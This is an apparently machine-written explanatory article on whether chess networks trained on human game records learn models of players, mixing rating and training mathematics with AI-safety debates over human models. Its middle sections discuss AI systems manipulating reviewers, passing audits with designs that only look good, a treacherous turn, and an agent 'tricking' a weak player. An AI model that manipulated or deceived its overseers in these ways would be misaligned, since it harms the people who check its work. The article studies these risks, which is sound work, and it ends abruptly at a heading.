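# Models of Human Players in Networks Trained on Chess and Other Game Records

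## How networks learn a game from human records or from self-play

Chess servers store the moves of billions of games between people, and researchers train neural networks on those records to predict the next move. Such a network may receive only the moves, without the players' names or ratings. But the players differ in strength, habits and patience, and a network that picks up those differences will predict better, so it may also learn about the people. This possibility interests AI safety researchers because some of them have proposed building powerful AI that has no model of human beings, arguing that a system able to predict people is better able to deceive them. They have named game-playing programs as systems that can do without such a model. Games are a good place to check whether a network has learned about people, because players' ratings, mistakes and thinking times are recorded.

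### What a game record holds

A game record is the stored moves of a game, often with facts about the players and the clock. The free chess server Lichess publishes its rated games, and by the end of June 2026 the collection held 7.95 billion games of standard chess. Each record gives both players' account names and ratings, the opening, the time allowed, the result and the way the game ended. Records since April 2017 also give the time left on the clock after every move, and about 6% of the games include a computer's evaluation of each position. In the sample record on the site, a strong player rated 2100 loses on time to one rated 2000 after thirteen moves. The computer marked two of the loser's moves as gross errors, both made under time pressure, with 14 seconds left on the clock after one and 2 seconds after the other.

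The ratings descend from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should take some 76 points from 100 games, in whatever mixture of wins and draws. The international chess federation, FIDE, works from a table, to which the formula is a close approximation according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. The table that FIDE (2023) approved gives the same 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points.

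After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E). With K at 20, FIDE's usual value for established players below 2400, the favorite in this example gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a loss. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo's system that also tracks how reliable each rating is. Ratings from different sites are not directly comparable. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports a mean Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. All these systems compute ratings from results, not moves, so a network that can estimate a rating from moves alone has learned a connection between moves and ratings that is not in the rating formula.

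### Learning from human moves

In an invented position, White's queen can capture an undefended pawn or retreat, but capturing lets Black trap the queen. Of 100 people who reached this position, 60 captured and 40 retreated.

A network's *policy* is the probability it gives each possible move. Suppose that at the start of training it gives each of the two moves 0.5. For every recorded move, the training program computes a loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave the move the person played. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, called the cross-entropy loss. With both moves at 0.5, this average is exactly 1 bit per move. A network that gave the capture 0.9 would do worse, at 1.42 bits, because each of the 40 retreats would have a loss of 3.3 bits. The lowest possible average is 0.971 bits, which the network reaches by giving the capture 0.6 and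 the retreat 0.4. Training on human records thus moves the policy toward the frequencies with which people choose moves, including blunders.

The same records can teach a network a *value*, its estimate of who will win. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained their network Allie on 91 million Lichess games with a loss of three parts: −log p for the next move, and the squared errors in predicting how many seconds the person would think and what the result would be. A value learned this way reflects how games between people turn out. If a queen captures a pawn and can then be trapped, but most opponents miss the trapping reply, the position after the capture will still get a fairly high value for the side that captured.

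McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg designed their Maia engines to predict the move a human player of a chosen rating would make, whereas chess programmers normally look for the move that should be played. Maia doesn't search through future moves when making a prediction, so the policy alone determines the result.

### Learning from self-play

A network can also learn without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that starts with random weights and the rules, plays both sides of every game and learns from those games. This training is human-free, meaning that the data include no human games, labels or feedback.

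What makes it work is *tree search*. Before each move the program explores possible continuations, one path at a time. At the end of a path the network evaluates the new position, and the program carries that value back up the path to the moves that led there. To decide which move to explore next, it picks the one with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P the policy's probability for it, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the position as a whole, and c a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second favors moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected.

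In the queen position, suppose the policy starts at 0.6 for the capture and 0.4 for the retreat, and c is 1.5, as in Braun (2026), *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. After 25 visits, the search has tried the capture 16 times and has begun to find the strong reply, so the capture's average value is −0.2. It has tried the retreat 9 times, with an average of +0.1. The capture now scores −0.2 + 0.26 = 0.06 and the retreat 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the next visit goes to the retreat. By 800 visits, the search might have tried the capture 120 times and the retreat 680 times.

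Those counts become the lesson. Training moves the policy toward the visit shares, here 0.15 and 0.85, and moves the value toward the final result of the game. AlphaZero's loss adds the two errors together, with a small penalty on large weights:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, v the predicted value, π the visit shares, p the policy, θ the network's weights, and c a constant different from the earlier c. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Search adds much of the playing strength in Braun's system, which trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The finished network played at about 1,658 Elo on Braun's scale when it chose moves by policy alone, and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

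The two kinds of training differ more in their data than in their networks. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one architecture for both in *Chessformer*. They trained one set of models on moves from Lichess games, and another on the search results from games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, had played against itself. Programs can also combine the two methods. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, used both 30 million positions from human experts and self-play (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

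However the policy was learned, the program must pick a move from it. To do so, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the *temperature*, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1 the policy is unchanged. At τ = 0.5 the human policy of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.69 and 0.31, and at τ = 0.1 the capture has a probability of 0.98. Low-temperature sampling therefore favors the most popular move, which in this position is a mistake. It helps when errors are scattered and the good move is the most popular one. *Transcendence* (2024) uses this condition to explain how a network can outplay the people it learned from.

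### What information about the player is worth

Of the 100 people, 50 are weaker players and 50 are stronger. Among the weaker players 45 captured the pawn, and among the stronger ones 15 did. A network without information about the player can do no better than to predict a capture with probability 0.6, which gives an average loss of 0.971 bits per move. If the network is also given the player's group, it can predict a capture with probability 0.9 for weaker players and 0.3 for stronger ones, which lowers the average loss to 0.675 bits. The difference of 0.296 bits is the *mutual information* between the player's group and the move, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

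This small calculation is the reason to expect a network to learn about players, even when nobody supplies their ratings. Strength is a *latent variable*, meaning that it shapes the data without appearing in it, and the twenty moves before the queen position carry clues to it. A network that uses those clues can lower its loss by part of the 0.296 bits, and training favors whatever lowers the loss. A program looking for the best move does not need these clues. Monroe and colleagues note that a full description of the current position (including castling rights and repetitions) makes the earlier moves redundant for play, while human choices may depend on more than the position. But the earlier moves also reveal plans, so better predictions from seeing them do not prove that the network is tracking the person.

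A related measure, *KL divergence*, gives the price of using the wrong probabilities. If moves really follow p and a network predicts q, the extra loss per move is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Predicting 0.6 and 0.4 requires 0.326 extra bits for the weaker group and 0.265 for the stronger group, which average to the same 0.296 bits as before. KL divergence also serves as a rough distance between policies, though its value generally differs between the two directions. The divergence of the self-play policy of 0.15 and 0.85 from the human one is 0.624 bits. Designers of agents that must play alongside people use KL divergence as a penalty to keep a reward-seeking agent close to a policy learned from human games.

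### Reading and changing a network's activations

A network computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, between receiving its input and predicting a move. If it tracks a player's strength, the activations should contain information about that strength. The standard tool for finding this information is the *linear probe*, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. Researchers run the network on many games in which they know the player's strength, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum of them that predicts the strength.

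A probe for "this player is strong" that uses only two activations might have weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. If a game produces the activations 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73 that the player is strong.

A probe's accuracy is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the same method on an untrained network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on the text of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time, and fitted probes for the contents of each square of the board. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares. The same method was right on 74.7% for a copy of the network with random weights, presumably because many squares are empty or hold the piece they started with. Probes for facts about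 players need the same check, since the activations derive from the moves, and even an untrained network may preserve some of what the moves reveal. Using a more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between activations and concept, so it can infer the concept even if the network doesn't. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the activations is less able to do this.

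A network also does not necessarily use the information that someone can read out of it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the disconnect between probe and network among the main limitations of probing. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of chess networks on this distinction, testing separately what a network encodes and how that knowledge affects its choice of move.

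To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and observe the output. The usual formula is x′ = x + αd, where x is the list of activations, d is a direction taken from a probe, and α sets the size of the change. In the toy example, adding half of (2, −1) turns the activations into 2.2 and −0.1, and the probe's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.97. The test is whether the network's moves change too. Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted its direction from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then checked the new moves against a board without that piece. The larger network made legal moves on that board 41% of the time without the intervention and 92% with it, so it had been relying on its internal board to choose moves. The intervention also blurred the network's representation of other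 pieces. Applied to playing strength, the same method gives a *skill vector*, a direction that makes the network play better or worse.

### Three senses of modeling a player

People who disagree about whether a game-playing network models humans often mean different things by it.

In the weakest sense, a network models human players if its policy predicts their moves. Counting how often its predictions match the moves played in new games is enough to establish this, but reveals little about how the network works internally. A network that assigned a particular capture a probability of 0.6 for every player would be modeling players as a group without distinguishing between individuals.

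In a stronger sense, a *player model* is an internal variable that tracks a fact about the player, such as strength, style or shortage of time. Finding a player model in this narrower sense requires a probe that beats the untrained baseline, and showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. The network's input also matters. Allie receives both players' ratings, so finding a rating among its activations would not be surprising. Karvonen's network received only moves, so any estimate of strength in it must come from them.

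The strongest sense is a general psychology: knowledge of how people think, want and err that is usable outside the game. Neither accurate prediction nor an internal skill estimate implies that a network has this knowledge. A variable that separates players who fall for the queen trap from players who don't may be useful only in chess. To show that a network has learned a general psychology, someone would have to apply what it learned to a task outside chess and find that it helped. Some large language models also predict chess moves well. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained mostly on ordinary text, matched 53.7% of human moves in their test, against 55.7% for Allie. Such a model may well have learned a good deal of human psychology, but it could have done so from the rest of its training text.

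## The view that powerful AI should be kept from modeling humans

Most plans for making powerful AI safe require the system to learn what people want from their choices, their stated preferences or their approval of its work, and then act on it. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons to be cautious about this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They use "human model" to mean any model of human preferences, or of other aspects of how people think and behave. A network that predicts human chess moves fits this definition, though their arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do most kinds of intellectual work. They wanted more practical research on systems that work without human models, which they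 considered a neglected area, but they did not call for a ban on such models.

### The need for an independent check

Their main example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't certain the system is safe, so they first run it on data about made-up cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favor. The developers must then decide whether to use the system for the real city.

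Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend on whether the system was built with human models. They distinguish what people want on reflection from how people judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving a design after a limited look. A system that has learned what people approve of can satisfy reviewers with a good design or with one that only looks good. Reviewers may not notice the difference, because they are using the same judgment the system has learned to satisfy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once someone optimizes for it.

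Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system has no model of the reviewers, it cannot tailor its designs to hide flaws from them, and perhaps 10% of its bad designs get through. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the system has learned what reviewers like, perhaps 80% of its bad designs get through. The probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53, barely above the 0.5 before review.

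Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human models increase the mutual information between a system's outputs and the judgment of the people who check them. They compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If reviewers reject a design and the developers debug the system and try again, they are selecting for versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. But this selection happens only when someone rejects a version. In a system with a human model, it is part of the system's own optimization and happens far more often.

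The argument is strongest where human judgment is the only test available. In Go, by contrast, anyone can measure a program's strength by counting its wins.

### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Developers might also have a sound theory of safe AI but implement it badly, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every design close to the intended one to be safe as well. If a system intended for a limited task ends up pursuing some objective without limit, they would rather the objective be something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something closely tied to human preferences. If a mistake turned a plus sign into a minus, a system with the second kind of objective would work to bring about what people least want.

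A faulty system could also use its knowledge of psychology against its operators by predicting their likely mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and their reactions to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that a system that models humans is very close "in design space" to one that manipulates them, so a small error could turn the first into the second.

If a system has an accurate record of human values and cares about satisfying them, outsiders could also try to control it by threatening those values.

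Two further arguments depend on how human-like the models become. The first is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a morally relevant being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings inside a computation "mind crime." The second is that a program searching for a good way to predict people, who pursue goals, may unexpectedly produce an agent, a component that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this only slightly more likely.

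They put the audit argument first and base their call for research mainly on it. It deserves that place because the problem can arise just from training a system to win approval, without a bug or a simulated mind. Manipulation comes next because it involves the same knowledge in a system whose aims have gone wrong. The sign error and the threats matter only if the system has human values among its goals, so a system that only predicts people would avoid both. Whether mind crime is possible depends on unsettled questions about which computations can have experiences.

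Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers decide early whether to use human models, since they should make the models very good if using them is a good idea and have none if it is a bad one. The choice of training data will partly affect whether an AI develops them. They think an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. They concede that it's hard to specify useful tasks for a system that knows nothing about people.

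### Training only on science and engineering

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes STEM AI, a training plan of this kind. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it considers nothing beyond those problems. Such a model might design proteins or invent nanotechnology, yet be much less able to deceive people than one that understood human behavior.

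Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, had serious doubts about the plan. He thought the best possible STEM AI would probably be hostile in effect, because some intermediate goals, such as acquiring more computing power, help with almost any task and can bring a system into conflict with people. The transparency check is meant to stop such a system from emerging in practice. But a model that reasons only about its science problems could still build other models, and those might reason about the outside world.

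Hubinger saw two possible fixes. Developers could try to prevent the model from containing any optimizer, meaning any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow only "myopic" optimizers, by which he meant ones that choose an output by a fixed standard and ignore its consequences. He hoped that either condition would be easier to enforce without human models, since modeling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

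His other doubts are about how useful the model would be. A model confined to science could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for major diseases, and could give its owners enough of a lead to invest heavily in safety. But it could not help with the safety research itself, because aligning an AI with humans requires modeling them, and STEM AI's safety depends on never doing so. It is the only one of Hubinger's eleven proposals with this defect. The new technology might therefore make it easier for others to build dangerous AI without making that AI any safer. Directing the model toward tools for alignment research, such as whole-brain emulation, might help, though he is unsure that it would.

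### What an overseer can tell apart

By 2021 Garrabrant thought the original post had left out his strongest reason for avoiding human models. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of the conversation in which Garrabrant explained that reason to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind.

In the new argument, modeling humans is "close" to manipulating them mainly in the sense that observers may be unable to tell the two apart, though Garrabrant still believed that a system doing one might start doing the other. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about humans for a legitimate purpose from one that is trying to manipulate them. Overseers could then enforce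 only the cruder rule, which forbids reasoning about people altogether. This argument gets weaker as tools for inspecting networks improve, and Shah was more hopeful about such oversight than Garrabrant was.

The argument also applies to training methods. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, people break hard questions into easier ones with the help of AI assistants, and a model learns to reproduce the results. The people usually judge the reasoning as well as the answers. Garrabrant argued that these judgments contain information about the people who make them, even if every question is about physics.

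Developers could avoid this by giving feedback only on results. The system would then have to develop its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, and might reason in ways that nobody understands. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant was undecided about which danger is greater. He considered the two dangers different in kind and wanted researchers to work on both approaches, because neither satisfied him. He thought there was a moderate chance that systems without human models would be significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible chance that they could "save the world". Shah thought that building systems with human models was far more likely to succeed.

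To check a system for human models, Garrabrant suggested using something like mutual information to test whether its contents share information with what humans do. The overseer treats the system as a "gray box", meaning that only some of its features are readable. An overseer who wanted a system without human models would hope to find almost no information shared between its activations and facts about people.

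Garrabrant warned that mutual information itself is not the right measure. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, thought the measure would at least have to exclude what follows from physics and other background facts. This seems right, since people are made of atoms and any system with information about chemistry therefore has some information about people. Garrabrant replied that the concept they needed, perhaps a "logical mutual information", did not exist yet.

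The audience also asked how to build an AI that doesn't model humans, when the usual method is to train a network on something like all the videos on YouTube. Garrabrant answered that "you can make a Go AI that doesn't model humans", and that methods close to self-play might work for physics as well. He offered this as an example and cited no measurements. Hobson added that unlimited computing power could solve Go by brute force, and Garrabrant imagined a STEM AI that gets very good at such tasks and then applies that skill to science.

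That property separates networks that learn by self-play from those trained on human games. The rules of Go determine the best move, so a program can in principle find it without any facts about people. But a program could not calculate from the rules of chess that 60 people in 100 capture the pawn. Garrabrant's remark is therefore plausible for programs that learn by self-play, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a network trained on human games.

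### Other ways to withhold knowledge of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a less strict limit. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that models minds only in ways its developers have approved. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about people's inner mental life. The genie could still understand the material world extremely well. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions inventing and deploying nanotechnology as a possible task. Yudkowsky hoped that restricting how the AI models minds would ease several problems at once, including mind crime and the manipulation of programmers.

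The restriction would be hard to enforce. The developers would need to reliably detect when the AI was trying to model a human, including when it was modeling something that humans had partly affected. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but they could not keep up with an AI that asked for a new one every second.

Christiano was skeptical, writing in a comment on the Arbital entry that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also argued that if an AI becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. That objection applies equally to STEM AI. Part of the answer is that the restriction could be temporary. Garrabrant told Shah that he did not want to rely on such systems forever.

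An earlier proposal limits knowledge of every kind. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recommends "knowledge metering", in which developers control what each specialized system learns. A system that designs hypersonic aircraft needs no knowledge of language or politics, and a separate system could handle communication with users. Drexler argues that intelligence cannot make up for some kinds of missing information. A system that has never encountered any vocabulary can't guess whether its users speak Chinese, English or Klingon. He wanted to prevent AI agents with plans for the wider world, and was not particularly concerned with human models. He warned that these techniques alone could not ensure safety, because narrow systems might have abilities in combination that none had separately.

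Christiano later examined a version of this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), which considers an AI that people train to answer questions. The AI might learn to answer honestly or to predict what a human would say, and either would earn the same reward in training. If the AI knew very little about humans, prediction would be harder, and honesty might be easier to learn than prediction.

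He decided against relying on this because a system can learn about people from the things they make, and from the training answers, which show how people see the world. He was also uneasy about any method whose safety requires keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly capable system.

A comment on Christiano's post discusses how developers might test for such leaks. They could train a second program, an adversary, to extract facts about humans from the model's internal states, and train the model to prevent this. But the adversary might learn the facts on its own. Measuring mutual information avoids this problem when the hidden fact varies at random, like the result of a coin toss. Facts about humans don't vary this way, because nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. The problem is smaller in chess, because ratings differ from game to game and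 researchers can probe a network's activations for them.

The strictest proposal would cut off every source of information about humans. In *Side-channels* (2022), David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argues that developers can prevent an AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology if they meet two conditions. First, the training inputs must be just as likely in an alternate universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI. Second, the computation must be deterministic, with no access to clocks, networks or random numbers. The result of a deterministic computation depends only on its inputs, so if the inputs carry no trace of humans, the AI has no evidence from which to infer facts about them.

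Several readers objected that real hardware is never perfectly deterministic, and one mentioned errors caused by cosmic rays. Dalrymple replied that memory faults occur 0.2 to 20 times per billion device-hours, and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of faults in the whole training run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. Readers also worried that a program might exploit processor flaws to build a makeshift clock, and one remained unconvinced that careful engineering could rule this out.

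The argument covers only what an AI can learn. *Side-channels* acknowledges that the AI's outputs can still influence their readers in ways that are hard to notice. Dalrymple's best example of a low-risk input is self-play in Go. A simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful for engineering but somewhat riskier, since it reveals more about our world. Records of chess games between people fail the test outright, because the octopuses would make different mistakes.

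## The view that human models come in by degrees and are often needed

Dalrymple's octopus test has only two outcomes, since the training inputs either carry traces of humans or don't. Rohin Shah thought that treating human modeling as yes-or-no leads people to say too many wrong things. In the 2021 conversation that Bensinger published, Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people.

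### How the task sets the degree

Shah mainly argued that a system's place on this scale depends mostly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on the source of its feedback. A system for physics would score low and a system for marketing would score high, even if people gave feedback to both. He favored steering AI toward tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales, but saw no need to abandon iterated amplification.

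He also doubted that a useful system could score zero, because a system needs some information about human preferences to do anything people like. Suppose a city's residents would be happy with only one of 1,024 possible bus networks, and a planning system has no information about which one. Someone must then supply log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about what residents want, whether through a written specification, examples or ratings.

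Garrabrant persuaded Shah that feedback on a system's reasoning brings in more human information than feedback on its results. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a marketing system. He made these numbers up, but they show how much he conceded. If the physics system starts with 1 unit of human information and the marketing system with 1,000, they end up with 10 and 1,010. The task still explains nearly all of the difference between the two systems, so Shah's main claim holds. But feedback on reasoning causes the largest relative increase in the systems that Garrabrant hoped to keep free of human models.

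Developers could run amplification on results alone, with people writing only their answers or a program scoring the answers. They could do the same with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this would defeat the purpose of both methods. Debate would become an ordinary two-player contest, much like AlphaZero's games against itself.

Shah's other argument concerns systems far more capable than people. He mostly accepted that a science-only AI would be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than humans, because it could not carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its operators. But a much more capable system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very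 quickly. With amplification, developers could at least hope they had already taught the system to try to help. The argument depends on the system having goals and some way of gathering information. Shah considered goals a reasonable worry, though perhaps not a certainty.

An audience member pointed out that a system might not need to learn about humans to attack whoever was running it, because it could reason about agents in general. Shah and Garrabrant both thought a plan for avoiding human models would probably have to exclude this kind of reasoning too, which makes the plan harder to carry out. Shah judged amplification more than a hundred times as likely to work as such a plan.

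### What Kumar and Garrabrant concede

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves describe several difficulties in *Thoughts on Human Models*, including that human information can enter through the task. A transit system exists to carry people, so a description of a good one reveals something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers meant them to stand in for a human problem. A developer could therefore remove all human text from the training data and still leave information about humans in the problems.

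It's also unclear whether giving people access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values would lead to a world they value, even if the system could prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom. Someone would have to translate useful goals into precise tasks that make no reference to people, without help from a system that models humans.

Precise written objectives usually leave out things that people care about, so developers prefer to give looser instructions and let the machine work out what they mean. Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate that step without modeling humans. Safety methods such as impact measures, which penalize an agent for its side effects, make most sense for agents that act in the real world. Those agents are likely to need human models anyway, even if the safety methods themselves appear not to.

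The last difficulty is competition, because modeling humans may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. Developers may want an AI to reproduce parts of human thinking, and those parts may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. A reader of Bensinger's transcript asked why companies would choose a safer method over whatever gives the best results soonest and most cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were.

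### Human data in the proofs of 2026

Shah's example of superhuman science without human models was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he expected that developers would usually have AI learn general reasoning from people, because this seemed much easier than rediscovering it through something like evolution. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this prediction, and mathematics is a subject that Hubinger's STEM AI was supposed to study.

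In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* identifies it as a large language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human-written text, so neither proof came from a system resembling STEM AI.

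The dispute over a third proof shows how hard it can be to keep track of human data. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal model's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems and had entered their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. By his own account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had learned from those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the pair's private data. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, as Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports. There is no evidence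 that the drafts contributed to the proof, but a developer this uncertain about its data could hardly certify that a model had learned nothing about people.

The proofs suggest that human data is a great advantage, but they can't show that it is necessary, since they involve no comparison with an equally large system trained without human text. They also weaken one argument for avoiding human models, at least in mathematics. Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified its 17 million lines with several checking programs. A model cannot pass such a check by learning what people find convincing, so the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted is possible for formal proofs, even if the system that wrote them has learned a lot about people. The system might still use that knowledge to manipulate someone.

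### Why some researchers want player models

Modeling players is the goal of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's work on the Maia engines. They expect people to keep working alongside AI in many fields after it surpasses them, because the transition takes time, regulations require human oversight, or people enjoy the work. An AI that approaches problems very differently from its human partners may be hard to learn from, or even dangerous to follow. They therefore want systems that reproduce individual human decisions at a chosen level of skill, and they argue that a program that could predict a player's mistakes would be a valuable guide.

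A teacher also has to understand how people improve. *Maia-2* (2024) explains that the original Maia engines could not support effective teaching tools, partly because each engine learned one skill level independently of the others. Some players on the same site are 2,600 rating points apart, and Maia-2 covers the whole range with one network. Monroe and colleagues say its successor, Maia-3, could be used for tutoring and for modeling the paths players take as they improve.

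So far, few results support the case for teaching. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman game-playing systems to teach people. A network may predict a student's next mistake without helping the student correct it, so accurate prediction is not evidence of good teaching.

The evidence on cooperation is better. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) set up team games in which a strong and a weak program played on the same side. In one version, a coin toss before each move decided which of them made it, and they could not consult each other. The weak program was a Maia engine that imitates players rated about 1100. The strong program on the opposing team was a small version of Leela Chess Zero, which learned by self-play.

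One of their agents had models of the other three players. For each possible move, it estimated its team's chance of winning under each of the four possible outcomes of the next two coin tosses, then chose the move with the highest average. It scored 66.5% against teams led by Leela, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another agent searched ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. It scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but about 60% in "hand and brain", a variant in which the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move. These agents clearly did not win because they were stronger. Resembling the weak partner was not enough either, since Maia did not succeed in the strong partner's place.

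Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the coin-toss games with the first agent, Maia lost an average of 3.37 percentage points per move on the agent's team and 4.21 on Leela's. The difference came partly from the agent helping its partner and partly from what the researchers call "tricking" the weak player on the other side. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that modeling people is close to manipulating them, and this is a small example, because the same model of a weak player was useful for both helping and tricking. A human partner would be harder to predict, since the weak players here were programs imitating people and the agent had an exact copy of them.

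### A deliberately narrow model

A model of people might be harmless if it were narrow enough. In a comment on Bensinger's transcript, annxhe imagined an AI with unlimited ability in physical tasks but no better understanding of other minds than a five-year-old's. Another version would get along well in one culture but have a poor model of a second and be unable to adapt. The commenter suggested that developers might prove such a limit by showing that a more powerful system can simulate the AI but not vice versa.

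A chess network's player model might be narrower still, and a model useful only in chess would be little help in deceiving an operator. But the proposed proof would not establish that a model is harmless, because misleading people doesn't require simulating them. Setting the queen trap, for example, requires predicting only one mistake. The protection comes from the limited range of situations the model covers, and it lasts only as long as the system cannot connect the model to other knowledge. A language model that also plays chess has an obvious way to do that, whereas a network that only takes in chess positions and outputs moves does not.

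### Four points in dispute

Kumar and Garrabrant expect training data to make a considerable difference to how much a network models human players, while Shah expects the task to matter more. Predicting human moves is a task about people, so both views suggest that a network trained to do it from game records will model the players to some degree. The two views could have different implications for a program that learns from the same records in order to win. Even a network that predicts moves might rely on the position and ignore who is playing.

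A program that trains only by playing against itself could still learn something about fallible players without encountering a human, because its opponent makes mistakes. Garrabrant's remark about Go assumes that training without human data avoids player models. Shah's doubts were about far more capable systems with goals, not Go programs.

Leela's results suggest that strength alone does not make a good partner. Hamade and colleagues also gave a copy of Leela further training in the team games, and it then beat teams led by the original. However, the copy practiced with Maia, which had learned from human games. A harder test would be whether a system that has had no contact with human data, even through a partner, can cooperate with real people.

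A human model confined to a game counts as one under the broad definition in *Thoughts on Human Models*. But the arguments about manipulation and unreliable audits concern knowledge that a system could use on the people overseeing it, and an estimate of a player's rating may be useless for that.

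## Inferring a player's skill from moves alone

A small example shows how much a network loses if it predicts human moves from the position alone and ignores who is playing.

### What earlier moves are worth
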